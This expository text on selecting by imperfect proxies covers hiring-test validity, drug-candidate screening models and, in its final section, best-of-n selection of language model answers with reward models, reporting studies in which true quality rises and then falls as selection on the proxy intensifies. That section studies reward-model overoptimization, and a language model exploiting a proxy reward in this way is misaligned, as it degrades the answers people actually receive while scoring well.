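If nine in ten applicants would do well anyway, no test can add more than ten percentage points. At a base rate of 5 per cent, a test with r = 0.50 nearly quadruples the success rate, but four out of five people hired still fail. (Drug companies searching for rare successes face this problem all the time.)

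Taylor and Russell took the base rate from a firm's current employees and assumed that applicants resemble them. If the firm already hires selectively, a smaller share of applicants than of employees would be satisfactory, so the tables give too high a success rate.

The results also depend on the assumption of joint normality. Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, constructed two sets of scores for imaginary workers, both with a validity of 0.65. In one set, everyone in the top four of ten score bands succeeded. In the other, performance varied most among the high scorers, and far fewer of them succeeded. An employer with enough records can avoid the assumption by making an expectancy chart, which is a count of the successes in each score band.

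### Brogden's result and the value in money

Dividing workers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory treats an adequate worker the same as an outstanding one. In 1949 the American psychologist Hubert Brogden looked at average performance instead and showed that the gain from selection is proportional to validity. This result is the response formula with job performance as the target.

By this standard, a test with r = 0.50 is half as good as a perfect one, compared with 13 per cent on the efficiency index. In the Taylor-Russell example, it raises the success rate by 34 of the 50 available points, or 68 per cent of the possible gain. That figure is higher because the success rate does not reflect a perfect test's advantage in choosing excellent workers over satisfactory ones.

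To express the gain in money, psychologists use a formula named after Brogden and two later authors, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser:

gain = number hired × years they stay × i × r × SD_y − cost of testing

SD_y is the standard deviation, across applicants, of the money value of a year's work. Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants hires 100, who stay for three years. If SD_y is $20,000 and r is 0.50, the gain before costs is 100 × 3 × 1.755 × 0.50 × $20,000, or about $5.3 million. Testing 1,000 people at $50 each costs $50,000, about 1 per cent of the gain.

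SD_y is the hardest input to obtain. *Impact of Valid Selection Procedures on Work-Force Productivity* (Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues, 1979) introduced a new way to estimate it and applied the formula to an aptitude test for computer programmers. According to Hunter and Hunter (1984), this work showed that the US federal government could save $376 million over ten years by hiring the better-scoring half of applicants instead of choosing at random.

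Few employers choose at random, however. If the employer in the example already uses an interview with a validity of 0.30, switching to the test adds only $2.1 million, because the gain depends on the difference between the two validities. The formula also assumes that everyone accepts the job offer, but the best applicants are the most likely to have other offers. Such gains cannot be added up across an economy, because a strong applicant hired by one firm is no longer available to the rest.

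### Estimating validity from people already hired

All these calculations require the test's validity among applicants, but employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Most validation studies are *concurrent*, meaning researchers test current employees and compare their scores with supervisors' ratings. In *predictive* studies, they test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. Observed correlations tend to be too low.

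A supervisor's rating is itself a proxy for job performance. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, and estimates of the reliability of a single rating average about 0.52 to 0.60. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation between test scores and ratings by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.28 / √0.60, or about 0.36.

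The correction removes random disagreement but not errors that supervisors share. Hunter (1983), in *A Causal Analysis of Cognitive Ability, Job Knowledge, Job Performance*, used 14 studies that measured performance by both supervisors' ratings and *work samples*, in which people carry out tasks from the job. In one model he considered, job knowledge directly influences the ratings. If that model is right, supervisors give some credit for knowing the job as well as for doing it.

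Ratings also differ in what they cover. Separate reviews estimated validity at 0.51 for cognitive ability tests and 0.37 for assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated tasks. But in studies that gave both to the same people and used the same performance measure, validity was 0.22 for ability tests and 0.44 for assessment centres. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the ability studies had looked almost entirely at performance of job tasks, while the assessment-centre studies used broader measures. A comparison of two proxies can therefore be misleading if each study uses a different measure of the target.

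The other reason is *range restriction*. Employees have already passed some kind of selection, so their scores are more alike than those of applicants, and the correlation shrinks as it did in the presorted melon crop. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.50 among applicants and an employer hires the top half on that test alone. The standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60 per cent of its value among applicants, and the correlation with performance drops to 0.33. The correction reverses this:

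corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. Here U is 1 / 0.60, or 1.67, and the formula turns 0.33 back into 0.50.

Researchers need the applicants' scores to calculate U, but they don't have them in a concurrent study. The employees were usually hired on some other basis, which narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that it correlates with the test. If an employer hired the top tenth by an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the variance of test scores would fall by 0.83 × 0.5², or 21 per cent, and U would be only 1.12. The calculation is the same as for the breeding values of selected parents.

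### The dispute over corrected validities

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of selecting workers. They gave ability tests a validity of 0.51, based on Hunter's earlier analysis of studies of the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. The average observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction, with a U of about 1.5, added nearly twice as much, raising it to 0.51.

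Sackett and colleagues rejected that second step. About 80 per cent of these studies tested current employees, and in the rest the employers did not see the scores. Even under very strict selection, a U of 1.5 would require the employers' own hiring methods to correlate at 0.80 or more with the test battery. The highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find between different hiring methods were around 0.50. Hunter got his figure by pooling employees from many jobs and treating the pool as the applicants for each job, but applicants for a single job are more alike than the people in that pool. In 264 later studies of the same battery, U was 1.06.

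They found similar problems in other reviews. Many reviewers had calculated U from the minority of studies with applicant data and applied it to every study. Others had inferred U from the share of applicants hired, which assumes that the test alone decided who got the job. This method can overstate U. At 174 American colleges and universities, for example, an average offer rate of 62 per cent would imply a U of 1.54 for scores on the SAT, an admission test, but the measured average was 1.2.

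Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction when they had no trustworthy value of U. They also included newer studies. The last column below gives the validity they expect nine out of ten settings to exceed.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
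| Biographical questionnaire, scored by what has predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Only some of the reductions come from leaving out the disputed correction for range restriction. For ability tests, that accounts for the drop from 0.51 to 0.36. The further drop to 0.31 comes from covering all jobs instead of only those of medium complexity, and from adding the later American studies and two European reviews. The figure for work samples is lower because it comes from a newer review, and the figure for experience is lower because it counts only experience gained before hiring.

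The variation in a selection method's validity between settings is as important to an employer as the average. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets comparable questions and interviewers score the answers systematically, have the highest average validity. But an employer who wants to avoid a poor result might prefer a biographical questionnaire, which has an average validity of 0.38 and varies less between settings.

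Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the case for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that a lack of information about restriction doesn't mean that no restriction occurred. They cite evidence that the standard deviation of ability scores among employees is typically 70 to 80 per cent of that among applicants. Correcting with that ratio would raise Sackett and colleagues' 0.31 to between 0.38 and 0.42. But concurrent studies contain no applicant scores, so anyone who uses such an average must borrow it from elsewhere, a practice Sackett and colleagues criticise.

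Oh, Mendoza and Le also point to older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies had similar observed validities. If range restriction were much weaker in concurrent studies, their correlations should be higher. This is only indirect evidence, because employees who take a test for research may try less hard than applicants who want a job, which could lower the concurrent correlations.

They propose taking the spread of scores among applicants across the national workforce and reducing it somewhat, because applicants for one job are more alike. For ability tests, an earlier study that Sackett co-wrote suggests a reduction of about 10 per cent. This is better than ignoring restriction if the workforce figures come from applicants, but the size of the reduction for a particular job is still a guess.

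*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023) criticises Sackett and colleagues for using no real-world data about restriction in concurrent studies. This criticism is overstated, since they cite the U of 1.06 from the later studies of the test battery. However, one battery cannot represent all hiring methods. Sackett and colleagues have since replied that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists, and that their concern is reviews of studies that do not report how the employees were hired.

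In *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, Schoen calls any use of corrected validities for selection dubious. This seems too strict, because the response formula requires the correlation with performance itself. But the right correction depends on the applicant pool. If a firm tests only applicants who have passed an interview, it needs the validity within that group, and correcting to the full pool would overstate what the test adds.

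The disagreement about ability tests is smaller than the gap between the published figures of 0.31 and 0.51. Sackett and colleagues get 0.36 when they assume a lower reliability for ratings and the greatest indirect range restriction they consider plausible. That is close to the lowest value their critics' figures imply. Researchers would need applicant scores for many more jobs to narrow the gap further, and Oh, Mendoza and Le call for public collections of such data.

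Ability tests are still worth their cost with either published validity figure. In the earlier example, testing costs $50,000, and the gain is about $5.4 million with a validity of 0.51 or $3.3 million with 0.31. The revision matters more when deciding whether to add an ability test to a structured interview. If the two correlate at 0.30, the index formula shows that adding the test raises validity from 0.51 to 0.63 with the 1998 figures, but only from 0.42 to 0.46 with the revised ones.

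Employers often have to weigh that gain against fairness. In the United States, the average difference between Black and White candidates is 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests and 0.23 in structured interviews, so giving more weight to the test usually means hiring fewer Black applicants. In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues re-examine this trade-off using the lower validities. If those are right, an employer who gives the ability test less weight loses less performance than the 1998 figures implied.

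## Screening drug candidates with laboratory models

Drug companies are looking for the rare compound that is both safe and useful to patients, whereas employers can usually assume that a fair share of applicants would do well. The companies can't try most compounds on people, so they measure how each one performs in a laboratory model of the disease, such as a purified protein, cells in a dish or a sick mouse. The true target is how useful the compound would be in the clinic, and the proxy is its score in the model.

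These proxies have become far cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that new synthesis methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make about 800 times as many compounds a year. Automation has cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Most of that cost comes from failures, and by the 2010s drugs were more likely to fail in clinical trials than in the 1970s. Scannell named the trend *Eroom's Law*, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's Law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

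Scannell and Bosley's explanation is that a small fall in validity can cancel out a very large increase in the number of compounds tested.

### The model

Scannell and Bosley's model has the same form as Taylor and Russell's, but with much rarer successes and much stricter selection. Each candidate has a score in the laboratory model and a level of clinical usefulness. The two are again jointly normal, with a correlation r that they call *predictive validity*. The company passes every candidate whose score is above a cut-off. The success rate is the share of these candidates whose usefulness is above a second cut-off, which very few candidates in the whole pool exceed.

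The cut-off on the score also represents the number of candidates tested, because a company that passes only the top ten-thousandth must test about 10,000 candidates for each one it takes forward. Scannell and Bosley extend the distribution to a multivariate normal to cover several laboratory models used in sequence, with one dimension for each model's score and one for usefulness.

In calculations for pools where one candidate in 100 or one in 100,000 would succeed, raising r, the correlation between a model's results and outcomes in patients, by 0.1 improved the success rate more than testing ten times as many candidates over much of the range examined. When r was very low, testing more candidates made almost no difference.

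A follow-up, *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022), assumes that one candidate in 1,000 would succeed and that the company passes one in 10,000. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 then doubles the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, about what the company would gain by testing 40 times as many candidates. With r still at 0.4, testing ten times as many would raise the success rate to about 8 per cent, and testing a hundred times as many would raise it to about 11 per cent.

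### How many candidates a gain in validity is worth

The formula for the average gain, i × r × σ_T, also shows how many more candidates a company would have to screen to match an improvement in validity. Suppose it keeps the best of 100 candidates and raises r from 0.5 to 0.6, which increases the average gain by a fifth. To get the same increase with r still at 0.5, it would have to raise i, the expected maximum, from 2.51 to 3.01, which takes about 460 candidates.

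This is far below the follow-up's factor of 40, mainly because the starting points differ. If a company passes one candidate in 10,000 at r = 0.4, the rule for the average gain implies that raising r to 0.5 helps as much as screening about 100 times as many candidates. The factor is larger from this starting point because selection intensity grows more slowly when selection is already strict, and because 0.1 is a larger proportion of 0.4 than of 0.5.

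Raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the average gain by a quarter however rare successes are, but the effect on the success rate depends heavily on that rarity. The table shows results for a company that passes one candidate in 10,000.

| Candidates that would succeed | Success rate at r = 0.4 | Success rate at r = 0.5 | Ratio | Increase in candidates with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 63% | 79% | 1.25 | 160-fold |
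| 1 in 100 | 21% | 35% | 1.65 | 80-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.1% | 10.2% | 2.0 | 47-fold |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18% | 0.45% | 2.5 | 23-fold |

(The follow-up's factor of 40 differs slightly from the 47 here because it uses rounded success rates.)

The same improvement in validity multiplies the success rate by a larger factor when successes are rare, because a small shift in the average of a bell curve changes the share of candidates above a high cut-off by a large factor.

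Testing more candidates also raises the average usefulness of the candidates passed, however, and the last column shows that it compares better with improving validity as successes get rarer. A more valid score raises that average but also narrows the spread around it. If the average candidate passed is not good enough for patients, only those far above the average succeed, and a narrower spread produces fewer of them. Scannell and Bosley likewise find that the success rate is relatively sensitive to the number of candidates tested when successes are very rare and r is high. Even in the last row, though, a company would have to test 23 times as many candidates to match a gain of 0.1 in validity.

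All these figures assume that the normal distribution holds among the top ten-thousandth of candidates, where companies have almost no data. Scannell and Bosley repeated the analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

### Several screens in a row

Companies usually test compounds on proteins or cells, then in animals and finally in people. For each stage, the *true positive rate* is the share of good candidates that it passes, and the *false positive rate* is the share of bad candidates that it passes. The ratio of good to bad candidates changes at every stage:

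ratio after all stages = starting ratio × (true positive rate / false positive rate at stage 1) × (the same at stage 2) × …

Suppose a company starts with one good candidate for every 1,000 bad ones, and each stage passes half the good candidates and a tenth of the bad. Each stage improves the ratio fivefold, so after three stages there is one good candidate for every eight bad ones. Good candidates are also lost at each stage, and only one in eight gets through all three.

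The rates at each stage must describe the candidates that reach it. If some compounds look good in cells because of a quirk that also makes them look good in mice, the mouse test will pass more bad candidates than it would from a random sample.

One good screen can be better than several mediocre ones. Scannell and Bosley assume that a tenth of candidates would succeed and that a tenth of all candidates would meet each screen's cut-off. They also assume that the screens' scores correlate with each other as strongly as with clinical usefulness (r). One screen with r = 0.9 then finds one good drug for every 14 candidates tested, compared with one in 33 for two screens with r = 0.7 and one in 70 for three with r = 0.6. The candidates that pass the single screen also have the highest success rate.

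Adding a screen can even lower the success rate if the new score correlates strongly with the existing one but only weakly with clinical usefulness. Among candidates with the same score on the old screen, those that score higher on the new one can then tend to be less useful. A breeder's selection index would give the new score a negative weight, but a screen with a minimum score selects for high scores.

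Companies can easily miss this problem because they usually judge each test by the next one. A cell assay looks valid if the compounds it picks do well in mice. Suppose the assay correlates at 0.7 with the mouse test, and the mouse test correlates at 0.4 with usefulness in patients. The assay's correlation with usefulness in patients could then be anything from −0.37 to 0.93. If the assay predicts usefulness only through what it shares with the mouse test, the correlation is 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28.

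### A cheap screen followed by a costly test

A company can discard most drug candidates with a cheap screen and run a more valid but expensive test on the rest. Suppose it has $1 million and needs one compound. The screen costs $10 per candidate and has a validity of 0.4, while the test costs $10,000 per candidate and has a validity of 0.8. Their errors are unrelated, and one candidate in 1,000 would succeed in patients.

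| Spending | Candidates screened | Candidates tested | Winner's expected usefulness, in standard deviations above average | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the screen | 100,000 | 0 | 1.75 | 7% |
| All on the test | 0 | 100 | 2.01 | 6% |
| Half on each | 50,000 | 50 | 2.96 | 42% |

The screen performs poorly on its own, passing only one or two of the 50 good candidates among the 50,000 screened. But a random set of 50 candidates would include a good one only about one time in 20, so screening makes it much more likely that the candidates sent to the expensive test include a good one.

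Spending anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent of the budget on the screen gives nearly the same result. Even a screen with a validity of 0.1 would be slightly better than none, because screening a thousand candidates costs the same as one test.

Raising the screen's validity from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the winner's expected usefulness to 3.18. Cutting the screen's price to $1 instead, so that the company can screen 500,000 candidates, increases it to 3.19. In this example, adding 0.1 to validity helps about as much as screening ten times as many candidates. That factor of ten is lower than the factor in the earlier table, partly because the screen no longer makes the final choice.

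### Did good disease models wear themselves out?

The calculations show that a small fall in validity would be enough to offset huge gains in screening, but they don't show that validity fell. Scannell and Bosley offer a historical hypothesis for why it might have fallen. A disease model with high validity leads to effective drugs, which doctors keep using after the patents expire. New drugs for the same disease then have to compete with good, cheap ones, so companies stop using the model and turn to other diseases. A poor model produces few good drugs, so the disease remains a target and researchers keep using the model.

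Scannell and colleagues cite models of stomach acid secretion as good models that industry no longer needs. They contrast these with tumour cells grown in the laboratory, which companies have used for decades despite high failure rates in cancer trials. These cells divide quickly, and the drugs researchers chose with them worked well in childhood leukaemias and a few other fast-growing cancers but did much less for most patients. A single value of r can mislead because the same model was valid for some cancers and nearly useless for others.

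In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk discovered the first sulfa drug after testing at most a few hundred dyes on infected mice. Decades later, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 automated screens for antibacterial drugs, each testing up to 500,000 compounds against isolated bacterial proteins, and found no broad-spectrum candidate worth a clinical trial. A compound that blocks an isolated protein may never get into a living bacterium, whereas any compound that cured Domagk's mice had already done so.

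In the model, if one compound in 1,000 would succeed, the top scorer among 200 compounds is about five times as likely to work when scores correlate with the true target at r = 0.8 as the top scorer among ten million when r = 0.2. But Scannell and colleagues chose those correlations for illustration. The later companies also wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which was harder than Domagk's task, and many compounds in their collections were of unsuitable types. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk's chemistry was even more limited, and that companies used methods like his to find broad-spectrum antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s.

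Hepatitis C gives stronger evidence that low validity can hold back drug discovery, because better models came before better drugs. The virus hardly grew in cell cultures, but in 1999 researchers created *replicons*, shortened viral genomes that copy themselves inside cultured cells. Companies used replicons in developing the entire first wave of drugs that act directly on the virus, which cure most patients. Replicons resemble the real infection less closely than whole viruses do, but they give clear, repeatable readings, so part of the improvement came from greater reliability.

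A 2007 review counted 97 stroke drugs that had shown some benefit in animals and gone on to human trials, but only two had clear evidence of working in people. One of the failures was tirilazad, which researchers gave to animals a median of 10 minutes after the stroke and to patients a median of five hours after it.

These cases show that invalid models waste money, but they don't show that average validity fell between 1950 and 2010, because nobody measured it. Scannell and colleagues also cite an analysis by Shih, Zhang and Aronov of about 10,000 drugs, which found success rates of 100 per cent for some combinations of mechanism and disease and zero for others. This variation fits the hypothesis, but companies often copy a mechanism that has already worked in people, so a high success rate may have little to do with the laboratory model.

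In the model, higher standards could also explain a lower success rate. Suppose r stays at 0.5 but patients and regulators come to expect more of a new drug, so that one candidate in 3,000 is good enough instead of one in 1,000. The success rate then falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. A fall in r from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower it by about as much, so success rates alone cannot show whether validity has fallen or standards have risen.

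In 2012, Scannell and his co-authors named four causes of the decline in drug R&D efficiency. Two involve higher standards, since new drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good old ones and regulators have become more cautious. The other two are the industry's habit of spending more whenever it has a problem and its excessive faith in molecular biology and mass screening. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that all four remain broadly correct for the period up to 2010. Worn-out models would therefore be one cause among several.

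A common alternative explanation is that researchers have already found the easy drugs. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely define "easy" and tend to infer it from the decline they want to explain. Scannell and Bosley's own hypothesis is a more specific version of the same idea, in which researchers use up good disease models first.

Since 2010 the number of new drugs per billion dollars has stopped falling but has not clearly risen. Scannell and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to genetics, which lets researchers match drugs and laboratory models to specific groups of patients. Projects with human genetic evidence for their target are roughly twice as likely to succeed. This supports the view that validity matters, although other changes in the industry could have contributed to the improvement.

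### Measuring and improving validity

Drug companies test in people only the candidates that did well in the laboratory, so they never learn how the others would have performed, just as employers never learn this about rejected applicants. Even the results they do get take years. It would take hundreds of candidates to tell with confidence whether the correlation between laboratory results and results in people is 0.5 or 0.7.

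Running drugs with known results in patients, including failures, through the laboratory model gives a direct estimate of r and shows where to set the cut-off. This works best for diseases in which companies have already taken many drugs into trials, but those are often the diseases that least need a better model. Testing the same compounds in several models also shows which models give independent information.

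Where such data don't exist, Scannell and colleagues recommend that experts judge a model on four points:

- how closely its biology resembles the human disease
- whether its doses, timing and measurements match those of a clinical trial
- whether the experiments have adequate samples, random allocation and blind assessment
- for which patients and treatments its results should hold

They want the experts to estimate r itself, with a range, because a score of 4 out of 5 means different things to different people. For Alzheimer's disease, they expect an expert to need several weeks to adapt the criteria and another week or two for each rodent model. The exercise can't prove that a model is valid, but it could have exposed the mismatch in the timing of stroke treatment before any trial began.

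The effort would be small compared with the possible benefit. In their financial model, raising the combined validity of all work before human trials from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every approved drug. The estimate depends on their assumptions about costs and sales. Several authors also have a commercial interest in the subject, including Scannell, whose consultancy has clients that sell screening and disease models.

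Scannell and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to pay for better models because the inventor of a model captures little of its value. A company can patent a compound, but once it publishes early trial results, competitors learn which target works and can pursue it without having paid for the model. Academics also have little incentive to check existing mouse models, because the work is slow and rarely leads to a prominent paper. Scannell and colleagues propose that companies working on the same diseases share the cost of better models.

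Standard methods of valuing drug projects also hide the benefit, because they assign each stage a single probability of success and treat the stages as independent. In work from 2025 that Scannell describes to Lubroth, he and John Mellnik split that probability in two:

chance of passing = share good × true positive rate + share bad × false positive rate

Suppose 30 per cent of candidates are good, and a trial passes 80 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad. It passes 45 per cent overall, and 53 per cent of those are good. If a better trial halves the false positive rate, only 35 per cent pass, but 70 per cent of those are good. Someone who valued trials only by their pass rate would rate the better trial lower.

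### Candidates designed with AI

Drug companies now use AI to choose targets and design compounds, which offers a partial test of these ideas. If AI only makes it cheaper to generate and score candidates, it should help most with properties that existing models already predict well, and less with showing whether blocking a particular protein helps patients. Scannell tells Lubroth that AI trained on results from unrealistic biological models will only produce wrong answers faster. He is more optimistic about companies that use AI to extend human data or realistic assays.

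Early results fit this distinction. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* reports that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, and about 40 per cent in Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works in patients. According to ProMarket, the analysis covered about two dozen molecules, and the historical success rate in Phase I is about 50 per cent. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, found that AI-enabled programmes at small and young drug companies had a Phase I success rate of 75 per cent over the latest three years.

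The 40 per cent success rate in Phase II is similar to the historical average, according to the analysis, but higher than the 29 per cent industry average cited in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. BioSpace also notes that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. If the rate represents four successes in ten, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 74 per cent, which is compatible with no improvement or a very large one.

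Differences in targets also complicate the comparison. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) includes the psoriasis drug zasocitinib in its review of AI-associated candidates. In March 2026 Takeda presented two Phase III trials of the drug, in which 61 and 52 per cent of patients taking it had at least a 90 per cent improvement in their symptoms, compared with 5 and 4 per cent on placebo (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, 2026). But an approved drug already acts on the same protein, TYK2, so companies knew that blocking it helps patients. The result supports the design of the molecule but is little evidence of whether AI can find new targets.

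Rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a better test because its developer used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that in a Phase IIa trial, patients on the dose it highlights could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks. That is itself a short-term proxy, because the disease progresses over years. The first patient in the Phase III trial received the drug or a placebo in September 2026, and Insilico plans to treat 320 people for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial, if all goes well.

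## Picking language model answers with a reward model

A language model can write thousands of answers to a question for less than it costs to have one person judge them, so developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers. They can then select far more strictly than breeders or employers can, but in some experiments the chosen answers got worse as the selection got stricter.

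### Reward models and best-of-n

A *reward model* is a language model that developers have adapted to output a score for an answer instead of text. They train it on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption is that the choice depends on the difference between two hidden scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

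Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Developers can also use the scores for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs of answers it ranks correctly. If scores and quality are jointly normal, an accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to a validity of 0.31, and an accuracy of 75 per cent corresponds to 0.71. Reward models in this range are moderately valid proxies.

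Checking whether the winning answers are really better would take many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large, fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. Because the gold model can also score every answer, they could measure how the true target changes as they select harder on the proxy.

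### Measuring selection by KL divergence

Instead of selection intensity, researchers who work on language models often measure how much selection changes the distribution of answers, using the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. They call the original distribution the *base policy*:

KL = average of ln(probability after selection / probability under the base policy)

The average runs over the answers after selection, and the unit is the *nat*. If selection changes nothing, the KL divergence is zero.

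For best-of-n it depends only on n. Let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). Among the winners, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives:

KL of best-of-n = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Answers drawn | KL in nats | Proxy gain in standard deviations | Gain in true quality at r = 0.5 |
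|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

The last two columns assume normal distributions. The proxy gain is then roughly 1.3 times the square root of the KL divergence, so the response rule predicts that true quality also rises in proportion to that square root, at r times the rate.

### Gold reward that rises and then falls

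Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the linear normal case, β would be zero and the best-of-n curve would be nearly straight. In the experiments, β was positive, so the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If β is a quarter of α, for instance, best-of-n peaks at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats), which takes about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

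Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached a higher peak gold reward. More training data also helped, but proxies needed at least about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is not a valid way to compare the strength of different methods. It can also rise when a model changes its wording in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the target reward.

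The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferences. With GPT-4 judging quality, the formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

In the gold-reward design, the proxy and the gold standard are both language models, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. Gao and colleagues also point out that their setup leaves out the gap between what human judges choose and what people want. The experiments therefore measure only part of the loss a developer could face.

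### How much preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far selection can usefully go with a given number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the base policy satisfies:

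gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM) )

The proof treats the two limits separately. The first uses a general inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f after selection is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base policy. Setting f to t times an answer's reward above the mean, for any positive t, gives:

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the right side smallest, √(2K)/σ, leaves a gain of at most σ√(2K).

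The second limit is the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the others, whose expected reward stays at the mean. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, so the gain can't exceed the expected maximum of about that many normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the limit. Their method compares every pair among √(2M) answers, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The selector then draws a random group of about e^K relevant answers and takes the highest-ranked one. If the human choices are noisy, the selector ranks answers by the share of comparisons they won, and the loss from noise approaches zero as the number of answers grows. For large budgets, the upper limit is at most √2 times what this method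 achieves.

Suppose one answer in a hundred is relevant. With 600 comparisons, the gain is at most 2.3 standard deviations, and the data become the limiting factor at 2.6 nats of selection, or picking the best of 34 answers. With 300,000 comparisons, the maximum gain is 4.2 standard deviations, so 500 times as much data less than doubles it. The data then become the limiting factor at 8.7 nats, or the best of about 16,000 answers.

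To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from up to 1,000 prompts. A language model then wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n they tried.

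For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak. A line in √M explained 80 per cent and a line in M 57 per cent, so returns to data clearly diminish fast. But a line in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(ln M). The two are hard to tell apart because, over the range tested, √(ln M) stays within about 4 per cent of its total rise from a straight line in ln M. For the larger proxies, the advantage of √(ln M) is clearer, at least with noiseless labels.

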